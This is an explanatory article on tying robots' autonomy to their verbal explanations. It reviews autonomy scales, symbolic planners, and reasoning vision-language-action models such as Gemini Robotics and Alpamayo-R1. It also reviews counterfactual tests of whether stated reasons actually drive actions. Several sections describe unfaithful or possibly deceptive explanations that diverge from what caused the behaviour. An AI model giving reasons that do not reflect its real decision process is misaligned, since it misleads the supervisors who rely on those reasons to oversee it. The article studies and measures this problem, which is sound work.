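# Explaining robot decisions in words before granting autonomy: the design principle and its evidence

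## The idea of explaining first and acting alone later

Robots that choose their own actions already drive cars and carry supplies around hospitals, and people have to decide how closely to supervise them. One proposal is that a robot should be able to give reasons for its actions in ordinary words before people let it act with less supervision.

For example, a self-driving car might slow and stop at a crosswalk and show the people inside a short reason, "approaching pedestrians". Zewe (2026) reported in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional have built a system that produces such messages. If the messages consistently match what the safety driver can see, including on the occasional trips when the car brakes for nothing obvious, the driver gets some idea of what the car responds to, which a clean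 driving record alone would not reveal. Under the proposal, this counts towards letting the car drive with less supervision. A car that brakes without giving a reason, or gives pedestrians as its reason on an empty road, stays under close supervision even if it has never hit anything.

Many engineers want robots that can explain their actions, and many want robots to earn independence in stages. This principle is distinct because it sets an order. A robot first explains in ordinary language why it is acting, or is about to act, as it does. People compare these explanations with the robot's actions for a while, and they give it more autonomy only if the two match.

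### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is how far a robot may act without a person approving or watching each action. Most cases fall into three degrees. In the first, a person approves every action before the robot carries it out, as when a hospital robot proposes a route and waits for a nurse to accept it. In the second, a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong, as a safety driver does. In the third, nobody watches, and people find out what the robot did afterwards, if at all.

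Finer scales exist. According to the short history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels for machines that people operate remotely under the sea, and the SAE levels of driving automation later showed that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort software agents by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their "approver" has less to do than the nurse above, since the agent asks for approval only in certain risky situations.

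Feng and his co-authors treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A capable agent still has low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each step, and a limited one can run unattended on a narrow task. The principle depends on this separation, because no one could grant or withhold autonomy if it came automatically with skill.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, a draft governance scheme from the small company Wybe Labs, apply the same idea to physical robots. Their scale runs from A0, where a person operates the robot remotely, to A5, full unsupervised operation. They offer no way to qualify for A5 because they think no available evidence could support it. Each permission covers one robot, one type of task and one site, so a robot's permission to work alone in a warehouse does not carry over to a care home.

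### Four reasons for asking first

If a robot explains an action before taking it, a person has the chance to stop it. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, describe a user who asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it set off for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The robot might explain that there is none left in the refrigerator: "Your younger brother drank it this morning." A user who knows there is another one behind the milk could call the robot back. In a car, the stakes are higher and there is less time. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) points out that an explanation after a collision prevents nothing, whereas a passenger who learns of the danger in time could pull an emergency brake. How useful a veto is therefore depends on the time between the explanation and the movement, which may be minutes for an errand and a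 second or two in traffic.

Predictability is a separate benefit because it lasts beyond a single action. Julie Shah, a roboticist at MIT who worked on the Motional project, told Zewe that technologies whose behaviour people cannot rely on and predict are "a shaky and unsafe foundation for their use". DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave a similar reason in its 2016 call for explainable AI. It said that people overseeing a new autonomous system need to know why it makes its decisions so that they "can decide how to use it in future missions" (quoted in Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself*, 2016), which is close to deciding how much autonomy to give it.

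The most concrete proposal for checking a robot's future behaviour through explanations comes from the nuclear industry. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, imagine a wheeled rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste and must keep its distance from the drums. An inspector asks, "why can't you go to Waypoint X?" A component called the Explainer passes the instruction to the rover's decision-making program as a dry run. The program tries to select a plan, fails because the waypoint is too close to a drum, and returns the obstacle, which the Explainer turns into a sentence. The inspector has tested a safety rule without sending the rover near the drum, and could do the same in simulation before the software controls a real machine. The dry run is possible because the program chooses among written plans using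 explicit logical statements about the world. The architecture confines neural networks to narrower jobs such as recognising objects in images. The researchers had not yet built the system, so the example shows how an inspection could go but not how well it would work.

Engineers want explanations to help them find faults. A robot's logs record nearly everything, but they take hours to read. Eoin Kenny, who led the research on the Motional car, contrasts "just wondering why the car stopped" with getting feedback that lets engineers test the system while it is in use. If a car stops on a clear road and the stated reason is a stopped vehicle, an engineer would first check what the car perceived. If the stated reason is a cyclist who really is there, but far off and riding away, the fault is more likely to be in the planner, the part that chooses what to do next.

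Accountability is another reason for robots to explain their decisions. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) describe a military robot that abandons a high-priority goal to pursue another and is then asked by its commander to justify the choice. They want such a robot to store the options it considered, the reasons for its choice and the points where events departed from the plan, and then to answer questions in a debriefing. Luckcuck and colleagues send all of their rover's information through the part that makes its decisions, and compare the result to an "ethical black box", an earlier proposal for a recorder in robots. A record helps an investigator only if it comes from the data behind the decision. A plausible story put together afterwards could end an inquiry too early.

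These reasons call for different kinds of explanation. To veto a movement, a person needs an explanation in words before the robot moves. Accountability requires a record made at the time of the decision, which people can read much later. Experts looking for faults can use either, and they can tolerate coordinates and jargon. A robot's explanations could therefore serve its engineers well but give a passenger nothing to act on.

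### Trust and reliance

Almost everything written on this subject mentions trust, usually as something explanations are meant to produce. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), which concerns explainable AI in general, follows the researchers Lee and See in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and interviews, and reliance by observing whether people follow the robot, approve its plan or leave it alone. People's reliance does not always match their trust. A passenger may rate a car as untrustworthy but never touch the brake, perhaps because they are reading.

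The principle also needs calibrated reliance, rather than more trust for its own sake. Reliance is calibrated when people leave the robot alone when it is right and step in when it is wrong. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar idea, "justified trust", which is confidence in a robot whose real abilities match what people expect of it and which communicates enough for people to understand its behaviour. The paper contrasts this with overtrust, where confidence exceeds ability. An explanation that raised confidence in good and bad decisions alike would make supervision worse, but it would look like a success on a trust questionnaire.

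### Who has argued for it

People wanted machines to explain their decisions before the current generation of robots existed. Some early expert systems, programs that reasoned from stored human knowledge, simply replayed their chains of reasoning. In 1994, W. Lewis Johnson described agents for tactical air combat that recorded their decisions and explained them on request. Langley and colleagues recount this history and argue that explanation is harder for robots, because a robot has to account for a long stretch of activity during which its plans changed.

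Manuela Veloso's group at Carnegie Mellon University worked on a version of that problem with its CoBots, wheeled robots that carry objects and guide visitors around the university's buildings. According to *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions* (Marquart, 2016), the robots had travelled more than 1,000 kilometres by late 2016, much of it unobserved, and the team began to wonder what happened on those trips. Other people in the building wondered too, and slides by Veloso (2017) list questions for a CoBot such as "What happened by the elevator?" and "Why are you late?"

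The group's answer was "verbalization", the conversion of a robot's experience into language. *Verbalization*, by Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, describes a method that starts with the robot's route as a list of map points joined by straight lines. The software attaches landmarks such as offices and kitchens to the points, keeps the part of the route the listener cares about, cuts it into segments and fills in a sentence template for each. Three settings control the result: the vocabulary (from coordinates to named corridors), the amount of detail, and the part of the route to cover. A plain version begins "I went straight for 8.5 meters and turned left". The same procedure can describe a route the robot has not yet driven, so in principle a person could hear the plan first.

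The CoBots are a natural precursor to the principle, but they differ from it in two ways. Their narrations describe where the robot went, with little about why it chose that route. Veloso spoke of asking robots about their choices as something people may want "in the future". The CoBots had also been travelling the corridors alone for several years before anyone taught them to describe a trip, whereas the principle puts explanation first.

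Companies now make larger claims. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 writes out its reasoning before it moves, which Parada (2025) says makes the robot's decisions more transparent. The chip company NVIDIA links explanation directly to autonomy. In NVIDIA's (2026) announcement of its Alpamayo driving models, chief executive Jensen Huang describes the combination of thinking through rare scenarios, driving safely and explaining decisions as "the foundation for safe, scalable autonomy". A later NVIDIA statement says that cars will explain their decisions and earn trust, and that the technology will then scale to millions of vehicles. These product announcements assert a link between explanation and safety without testing it.

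Researchers have come closer to making explanation a condition of autonomy. Langley and colleagues write that autonomous agents must be able to explain their decisions before humans will trust them, which is more a prediction about trust than a rule about what agents may do. Sakai and Nagai call the ability to explain "an essential requirement for an autonomous robot". Mazzola and colleagues count transparency among the "essential prerequisites" for deploying robots among people. McCarthy Tétrault's *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble* reports that a UK House of Lords committee went further in 2018 for AI in general, saying that nobody should deploy a system that substantially affects a person's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. None of these statements makes a robot's degree of autonomy depend on how well its explanations have held up, so none covers the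 whole principle.

Eide and Holt come nearest to this idea. Their proposed certification for health care robots requires a minimum score for "decision transparency", which covers whether a robot can summarise its reasons after acting, whether those reasons are consistent with its behaviour, and whether supervisors without technical training can audit them. A certified robot then starts work in a care home under supervision. In their example, to move up to conditional autonomy it needs at least 400 supervised hours at the site and no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. It must also follow its fallback procedure at least 98% of the time when something goes wrong, and have no unresolved serious incidents.

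This scheme puts explanation before autonomy, with some qualifications. The robot explains its actions after taking them, so the explanations give no one a chance to veto an action. The explanation test also applies only before the robot starts work. After that, the thresholds for promotion are based on hours, interventions and incidents, and a run of poor explanations would not by itself hold the robot back. The scheme is a draft, and it presents its numbers as proposals that no deployment data has yet confirmed.

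In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a scheme in which software agents earn autonomy separately for each skill, without ever having to give reasons for their decisions. A skill moves up when people correct its output less often than they did three review periods earlier, the correction rate is below a fixed limit, and a human signs off. If quality falls, the skill drops back automatically. The scheme's weakness, which they acknowledge, is that a low correction rate may mean either that the work is good or that the reviewer has stopped checking. A defender of the explanation principle would reply that stated reasons give the reviewer something to check besides the outcome, but this reply holds only if reviewers do check the reasons and the reasons are true.

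### What the principle needs

Four things have to hold before a robot's explanations can justify more autonomy.

The explanation must be faithful, which is researchers' term for one that matches what drives the action. Suppose a car brakes because of a shadow, and its language model outputs "pedestrian" because pedestrians are the usual reason for braking at a crosswalk. The safety driver would then approve a decision that the car never made. Mazzola and colleagues warn that explanations from language models can be convincing without reflecting the system's internal reasoning. If this happens often, all four reasons for the principle fail, and well-written explanations make the problem harder to notice.

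People must also understand the words well enough to form a correct mental model of how the robot works and what it will do next. Explaining every action in full does not help much, because, as Sakai and Nagai point out, it would overwhelm the user with detail. Some people near a robot may not speak its language, which is one reason *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* questions whether explanations are the key to public trust and favours less explicit signals. Asking people whether an explanation was clear is a weak test of understanding. Langley and colleagues suggest a harder one, which is whether people who have dealt with the robot can predict what it will do in a new situation.

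Explanations have to improve oversight. A person may understand a robot well and still miss its mistakes, or may relax because the explanations sound competent. Reading also takes time, and Luckcuck and colleagues caution that too much information could delay an operator's own decisions at a critical moment. People who receive explanations should catch more of the robot's errors, or catch them sooner, than people who watch the same robot without explanations, and they should not interrupt it more often when it is right.

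Finally, a robot's behaviour under supervision must predict its behaviour alone. Because of this problem, Eide and Holt rule that evidence from a care home cannot justify autonomy in a private household. They also cap the autonomy of robots that learn on the job, since such a robot may behave differently after a month. Removing the supervisor also changes the situation, because the person who used to move a chair out of the robot's way is no longer in the corridor. Explanations could in theory help more here than a count of hours without trouble. Four hundred such hours in an empty corridor are little evidence of how the robot will behave around a crowd of visiting children, but people who knew what the robot responds to could reason about this before the children arrive.

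## How a robot puts its decision into words

Robots produce explanations in three ways. A program can translate the contents of the robot's planner into sentences. A separate language model can use logs or video to describe what the robot did. Or a single model can write reasoning text and then output the movement.

All three methods can produce the same sentence. Sakai and Nagai's household robot, on its way to the pantry for a fizzy drink, could use any of them to say "There is none left in the refrigerator." The methods differ in where the sentence comes from, which determines how it can go wrong.

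### Translating the planner's state

A symbolic planner works with written statements of facts, goals, and rules. Each rule lists the conditions and effects of an action. For the drink, the facts might be that the pantry holds a fizzy drink and the refrigerator holds none. The goal is that the user has a drink, and a rule lets the robot fetch an item only from a place that contains it. The planner rejects the refrigerator because that condition fails. Since the failed condition is already a statement, a program can turn it into a clause beginning with "because".

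*Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) describes DIARC, an architecture that lets real robots put their decisions into words. In one demonstration, a person asks a robot for a mug. The software converts the request into a logical statement of the person's goal, that the robot has given them the mug. The robot's database records that the mug belongs to Ravenna and includes a rule that using someone's property without permission is improper. The action "give" has a precondition that using the object must be proper. The robot has no record of Ravenna's permission, so the precondition fails and the robot refuses. The sentence generator then looks up the statements the rule relied on, the same ones that stopped the robot from handing over the mug, and adds them to the refusal: "because it belongs to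 Ravenna, and I need Ravenna's permission".

The robot puts expected outcomes into words in the same way. In another demonstration, a robot is holding a knife with its arms raised, and the person in front of it tells it to let go. The robot has one rule that releasing a knife in this position could harm the person, and another that anything with a possible harmful effect is unsafe. It replies, "I should not release it, because releasing it is unsafe." The generator leaves out the step about harm to keep the answer short, but the robot could supply it if the person asked.

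A full explanation of the trip to the pantry would combine a goal, a belief and an expected outcome: "To get you a drink, I am going to the pantry, because the refrigerator has none and I should find one there."

A probabilistic planner works with probabilities instead of plain facts. It scores each action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding the results and subtracting a penalty for the action. Suppose a cold drink from the refrigerator is worth 10 points and a warm one from the pantry is worth 6. The planner estimates a 10% chance of finding a drink in the refrigerator and an 80% chance in the pantry. The penalty is 1 point for going to the refrigerator and 2 for going to the pantry. The refrigerator scores 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 and the pantry scores 0.8 × 6 − 2 = 2.8, so the robot goes to the pantry.

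A program that explains this choice has to decide which of the six numbers to mention. One method is to change them one at a time and see which changes reverse the decision. If the chance of a drink in the refrigerator were above 38%, the robot would go there, so "there is probably none left in the refrigerator" is a fair reason. Doubling the penalty for the walk to the pantry would not change the decision, so "the pantry is close" would be a poor explanation even if it is true.

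In the simplest case, a translated sentence is wrong because the planner has a false belief. If another bottle is behind the milk, the sentence is wrong about the refrigerator but still correctly explains why the robot turned away from it. The user can correct this kind of error as soon as they hear it.

Other errors are harder to notice. One of the robots that Scheutz and colleagues used has wheels and no legs. After a person teaches it the steps of a squat, it still refuses to do one and gives the reason "I do not know how to crouch down". The robot is physically unable to crouch, but its database doesn't record this, so the software treats the problem as a missing skill. A person who believed the explanation might try to teach the robot to crouch.

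A true reason can also be incomplete and give a person the wrong idea of what would change the robot's decision. When a person tells another robot to walk backward, the robot answers, "I cannot move back because I do not have rear sensors." Its rules would also let it move if it had reliable information that the area behind it was safe, but the generator mentions only the most important reason. The person replies that the area is safe, and the robot refuses again because it does not trust them.

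The method can also explain only what the planner decides. If a neural network recognised the bottle or chose how to grip it, no logical statement records why, so there is nothing to translate. Scheutz and colleagues' evidence is four demonstrations, all refusals in simple situations. They acknowledge that judging the wider effects of an instruction is far harder, and that people may not wait while a robot works through them. They suggest that a robot that runs out of time could refuse, or at least tell the person that it has not checked everything.

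### Describing the behaviour afterwards

Many current robots have no list of facts and rules to translate into words, because a neural network turns camera images directly into movements. A separate language model can still describe in ordinary language what such a robot did, using a record of the trip such as positions, commands or video. This works with almost any robot because it doesn't require changing the software that controls the robot.

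Veloso's CoBots narrated their routes in a similar way, using templates. A log of positions can show where a robot went, but it is less useful for explaining why. Suppose the log of the drink errand records the request, the route to the pantry and the return, but not the chair that blocked the robot's way to the refrigerator. A language model may well write that the refrigerator had no drinks left, since that is a common reason for such a detour, and nothing in the log would contradict it. Scheutz and colleagues warn that explanations produced after the fact for neural networks could be outright "deceptive", because nothing guarantees that the stated reason drove the behaviour.

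Too much information can also lead to a wrong explanation. A model that has watched a video of the whole errand, in which the robot finds a drink in the pantry, may write that the robot went there because the drink was there, although the robot was only guessing when it set off. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on a driving model, reports this fault in collections of driving explanations. The people or programs that wrote the explanations had access to the entire clip, and some of their reasons refer to events that had not yet happened when the driver acted. Ending the video at the moment of the decision removes this error, but the describing model still has to guess what the robot based its decision on.

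Language models do better on questions that the record can answer. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model by Duan and colleagues that was specially trained on robots' failures to explain them in natural language. Failures suit this method because the cause of a dropped cup, unlike the cause of most choices, is often visible on video.

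Google DeepMind's robots use a model that judges from camera images whether a task has succeeded. This can be difficult, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) gives the example of a robot moving a pack of biscuits from a basket to a shelf, where no single camera shows enough to tell whether it has finished. A slow answer is also of little use, because the scene has changed by the time it arrives. In the team's tests of long tasks, the robot failed in 22% of cases, including 4% in which it ended a step too early or too late. An account based on the same judgement would contain the same mistake. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the version released in July 2026 can also pinpoint when key events occur. That would help a model describe an errand accurately, but it would not reveal why the robot chose a particular place,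 such as the pantry.

Better records would help more. If the robot saved the options it considered and its beliefs at the time, as Langley and colleagues recommend, the language model would only have to put them into plain words. An investigator could then compare the model's account with the saved data.

### Writing the reason before moving

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements. A reasoning VLA writes text first, and that text becomes part of its input when it generates the movement. On the drink errand, it might receive an image of an open refrigerator, write "No fizzy drink here, so try the pantry", and then generate the commands that turn the robot's wheels. The sentence may not give the real reason for the movement, even though it comes first and the same model produces both.

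The mathematics shows why this may be false. The probability that the model produces a particular text and a particular action is

p(action, text | observation) = p(text | observation) × p(action | text, observation)

The vertical bar means "given", and the observation includes the images and the instruction. The model first produces a text based on the observation, then an action based on both the text and the observation.

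The model can still use the observation when it chooses the action, so the action may not depend on the text. If training has taught the model to get everything it needs for driving from the images, then p(action | text, observation) equals p(action | observation) for any text. The equation still holds, because it is the chain rule of probability, which is true of any two quantities whether or not one influences the other.

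Words and actions can also match most of the time without any connection between them. For example, a robot that faces the same scene many times might name the pantry on 90% of trips and the refrigerator on the rest, but drive to the pantry on 95% of trips regardless of its text. The text and the destination would agree on 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of trips. If the robot instead followed its text 95% of the time, they would agree on 95% of trips. Over 30 trips, an observer would expect about 26 matches from the first robot and 28 or 29 from the second, which is too small a difference to rely on. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change the text and see whether the destination changed.

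Designers could prevent the bypass by hiding the images from the part of the model that chooses the movement. That part would then have only a sentence to work from, which would not contain enough detail to guide a hand to the neck of a bottle. Some designs instead require the model to base its decision on a limited set of named concepts, as in the car from MIT and Motional.

### Planning and acting in Gemini Robotics

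Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 divides the work between two models. The planning model handles conversation with the user, looks up information, breaks the task into steps and determines when each step is finished. The action model, a reasoning vision-language-action model, turns each step into movement.

The Gemini Robotics Team illustrates this with a request to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. The planning model reads the user's itinerary and a weather forecast, with permission, and issues instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model breaks each instruction into movements that take a few seconds, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe. It may also write smaller steps before carrying them out, such as moving the gripper to the left or closing it.

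The robot packs the jacket because of the forecast, which only the planning model has read. A user who wants to know why the robot chose the jacket therefore needs the planning model's reasoning, because the action model's text covers only how to pick it up. The division also makes the bypass less likely for some decisions. An image of a wardrobe doesn't show the weather in London, so the action model depends on the written instruction to choose the right jacket. But it can work out how to grip the sleeve from the images alone, whatever its text contains.

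On the drink errand, the planning model would write that the refrigerator is empty and instruct the action model to fetch a drink from the pantry. The action model might then write "turn left towards the pantry door". If the planning model has misread the image of the refrigerator, its reason is false but still explains why the robot went to the pantry. If the action model has learned to head for the pantry whenever its input contains the word "drink", the instruction may have made no difference.

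The action model alternates between writing and moving throughout a task. In one example, a humanoid robot packs objects into a white bag. Before each movement, the model writes the next step, such as picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and describes the motion, such as "left arm moves forward". Once the robot has the ball, the written step changes to putting it in the bag. When a water bottle slips from the right hand and lands near the left, the step changes to picking it up with the left hand. Most of the text describes what the robot is about to do, and little of it explains why.

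The team compared the action model with this writing switched on and off. With it on, the model made considerably more progress on multi-step tasks, such as sorting clothes by colour. The team thinks this is because the model solves two easier problems instead of one hard one. It first uses what it has learned about images and language to turn a broad instruction into a short, specific step, and then turns that step into movement. The result is evidence that writing affects the movements. However, some of the benefit could come from the extra computation that writing allows, and an average over many tasks cannot show which sentences determined which movements. The team also states that the text lets people predict the robot's next steps and increases trust and safety, but supports this with examples rather than tests on people.

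The planning model greatly improved progress on eight longer tasks, including sorting rubbish by rules the robot had to look up online. The action model alone scored up to 44% for progress, while the two models together often scored nearly 80%. Planning errors were much rarer with Google DeepMind's specialised planning model (9%) than with a general-purpose one (25.5%). A wrong plan matters for explanations too, because the robot may follow it faithfully and accurately explain a bad decision.

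Google DeepMind has since replaced these models. Parada writes that Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, keeps the same division, with one model planning and communicating with people and another turning images and language into motor control. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) specifies that the planning model outputs text. Parada writes that the system lets robots "reason through every movement", but does not specify whether the action model puts this reasoning into words. Parada's summary of the November 2026 model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) emphasises dexterity, reliability and safety, and leaves open whether the model still writes its reasoning. The results for version 1.5 may therefore not apply to the current robots.

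### Alpamayo-R1 and its training data

Alpamayo-R1, which drives a car, also writes before it acts. Its inputs are images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and, optionally, navigation instructions. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason writes the reasoning text and then a coded version of the trajectory. Another network, the decoder, converts the code into a smooth path that a car can physically follow. The path is made up of 64 positions, a tenth of a second apart, each with the direction the car should point.

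NVIDIA's researchers define the task as a sequence of images, past motion, reasoning and trajectory, in which each item depends on all the earlier ones. This is the same factorisation as before, so the trajectory can depend directly on the images as well as on the reasoning text.

The model takes 99 milliseconds to go from images to trajectory, so although the text comes before the movement, no passenger could read it in time to veto the start of the manoeuvre. Because the planned path extends about six seconds ahead, a passenger might still learn why the car is changing lanes before it finishes.

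To learn to write reasons, the model needs recorded drives with explanations attached. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier datasets for vague advice, such as telling the car to be cautious, and for superficial causes, such as "sunny weather" or "wide roads". NVIDIA's "chain of causation" labels are meant to link a specific driving decision to evidence that was visible before the decision. For example, the label for a recorded stop might be "Stop, because a pedestrian is stepping onto the crosswalk." NVIDIA uses both software and people to produce the labels.

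Cosmos-Reason learns physical common sense from 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video. It also trains on 24,700 examples based on driving videos, some with reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, another company's language model. The researchers then train the model to output trajectories, and fine-tune it on the chain-of-causation labels so that it writes a reason first. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs and learns to favour those that score well for reasoning, trajectory and agreement between the two.

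The labels can make the model's reasons more specific, but they contain no information about what determines the model's own choices. Each label records why an action looked reasonable to the person or system that wrote it, which may differ from the driver's real reason. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write reasons like those in the labels and to drive like the people in the recordings. On an ordinary street, it could do both well without any link between them, because it can produce the sentence and the braking separately from the same image of a pedestrian. The reward for agreement is meant to strengthen this link.

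Alpamayo-R1 drives better than a comparable model that outputs only trajectories. Its planning was up to 12% more accurate in difficult cases, and in simulation it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These figures are a good argument for training a driving model to reason, but they do not measure how often the text determined the path, because they compare whole systems.

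### Learning to describe and move at the same time

Wulff and colleagues studied whether a model moves better when it also learns to describe its movements. They used recordings of a robot arm pushing objects on a board, split into short, captioned episodes. Their model receives a camera image and a long-term goal, and outputs a description of the next step together with the movement. They divided the possible movements into numbered bins and added a special word to the model's vocabulary for each bin. The model could then learn to produce both descriptions and movements by predicting the next word.

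The researchers scored the movements by comparing their direction with that of the expert's movements in the recordings. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. Some models first trained on about 95,000 examples of naming a robot's next step from an image.

| Practice on robot questions | Movement only | Description and movement |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.015 | 0.011 |
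| Yes | 0.011 | 0.160 |

With 50 bins per dimension, describing the movement helped only the models that had practised. With 10 bins, it also helped without practice, with a score of 0.145 compared with 0.006 for movement alone. All these scores are low, and even the best model usually chose a direction well away from the expert's. The researchers did not test whether it could complete the tasks. One possible cause of the low scores is the training method, which penalises every wrong bin equally, however far it is from the correct one.

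The researchers also changed the order of the outputs. The score was 0.011 when the description came first and 0.038 when the movement came first. The difference is too small to mean much, but it gives no sign that the description influenced the movement. When the movement comes first, the description cannot have influenced it, because the model is describing a decision it has already made, perhaps only a fraction of a second earlier.

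These descriptions also leave out why the robot is moving. Wulff and colleagues aim for transparency, by which they mean showing what a robot is doing and how, so that people can work out why for themselves. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee that the description adheres to the executed trajectory", so a household robot trained this way could say it is going to the pantry and then drive to the refrigerator.

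## Tests of whether the stated reason drives the action

Reasoning text can improve a robot's performance without driving its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), from Stanford researchers, distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reaches its decision. The researchers had people evaluate a leading driving model and found that better reasoning did not consistently go with a better trajectory.

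Training a robot model to write its reasoning can improve its performance even when the text does not cause its movements. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenVLA, an openly available model, with a simulated robot arm on 90 tasks, such as putting a book on a shelf. The ordinary version, which writes nothing, succeeded in 62.0% of trials. A version that wrote its reasoning before each movement succeeded in 67.1%, and one that wrote the same reasoning after each movement succeeded in 69.2%. Text written after a movement cannot have caused it, so that version's improvement must come from training. Learning to write about the task apparently taught the model something that also helped it move. The same may be true of the improvements that NVIDIA and Google DeepMind report for models that reason before acting.

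### What a test of faithfulness has to show

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for a faithful explanation from a self-driving car. The car's trajectory must depend on the meaning of the reasoning text, and the text must track whatever in the scene produces the trajectory.

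Neither requirement depends on whether the text is true. If the household robot wrongly writes that the refrigerator is empty and goes to the pantry because of what it wrote, the sentence is still faithful. If the robot would have gone to the pantry anyway, the sentence is unfaithful even when it is true.

Most of the tests are counterfactual. An experimenter can edit the text, changing "pantry" to "refrigerator", and see whether the robot changes its destination. The experimenter can also erase the object named in the text from the camera images, or force the robot to act before it has finished writing. A simpler check compares the direction the robot states with the direction it takes. This needs no intervention, but it can only catch mismatches, since the text and movement can agree even if the text has no influence on the movement.

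### Five edits to the text of four driving models

Manalu and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea carried out the most thorough of these studies, testing AutoVLA, ORION and two NVIDIA models, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. AutoVLA writes its text and then its trajectory in one sequence. The Alpamayo models write a single sentence, and a separate network then produces the trajectory. ORION's planner receives a numerical summary from the language model instead of the written words, so edits to ORION's text have a less direct route to the trajectory.

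The researchers let each model write its reasoning for a scene, changed the text, and had the model produce a new trajectory from the same images. They made five kinds of edit:

- They deleted the text.
- They replaced it with filler, a row of dots of the same length.
- They had a language model rewrite the decision as a mistake, so that "nudge left" around a truck on the right became "nudge right" around a truck on the left.
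- They negated the decision with a fixed template, so that stopping for a pedestrian became driving on along a clear road.
- They swapped in a decision from another scene, such as speeding up to follow the car ahead instead of slowing for speed bumps.

A model may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The researchers therefore also had a language model paraphrase each text, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

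effect of an edit = d(edited, original) − d(paraphrased, original)

Here d is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. If a false reason moves the trajectory by 0.8 metres and a harmless rewording moves it by 0.2 metres, the effect is 0.6 metres. They also checked the procedure by reinserting each model's own unedited text in the same way.

A shift of 0.6 metres could be large for one model and small for another, so the researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far each trajectory moved. The average was between 2.4 and 3.3 metres. The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of that movement. The study used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, both collections of recorded drives.

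| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Mistake | Negated | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 19 | 18 | 14 |

Removing the reasoning text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than replacing it with a false reason did. Both seem to need text that looks like reasoning in the usual place, but its content matters much less. For ORION, the mistaken decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

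Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. Its largest response, to the mistaken decision, was 19.46% of its response to blank cameras. However, deleting its text had hardly more effect than paraphrasing it. The model can evidently produce much the same trajectory without writing a reason, although a false reason can alter that trajectory.

The two Alpamayo models share a design and, according to Manalu and colleagues, differ only in the last part of their training. The released copy of Alpamayo-R1 was trained only on examples, while Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning can make a trajectory more sensitive to the text, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

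Even a perfectly faithful model would score well below 100% on small manoeuvres, so 19.46% does not measure the text's share of the decision. Blanking the cameras removes all of the car's visual input, whereas an edit changes one decision. If the edit turns a half-metre nudge to the left into a half-metre nudge to the right, a car that followed it perfectly would move about a metre from its original trajectory, less than a third of the 3.28 metres that blanking the cameras produced.

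The mistaken decisions moved Alpamayo-1.5's endpoint by an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which looks worse for stops than for nudges. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that carries on instead of stopping should end up tens of metres further along. Because the average combines nudges and stops, it can't show how completely the car obeyed either. It also ignores direction, so a trajectory that moves the wrong way counts as much as one that follows the edited text. It would be better to compare the car's trajectory with one that carries out the edited decision.

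### Removing the object that the text names

Editing the text tests whether the words influence the movement, but not whether they correctly identify what mattered in the scene. To test that, Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in each model's explanation, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images and ran the model again.

A shadow or reflection can reveal an erased object, so the researchers compared three erasing programs, had five people rate the results, and chose one that also removes shadows and glare. They threw out cases in which traces remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. This left 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

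In all of these cases, the new text stopped treating the missing object as present, so the models were not writing stock reasons regardless of what the cameras showed. But a program that only described pictures would also pass this part of the test.

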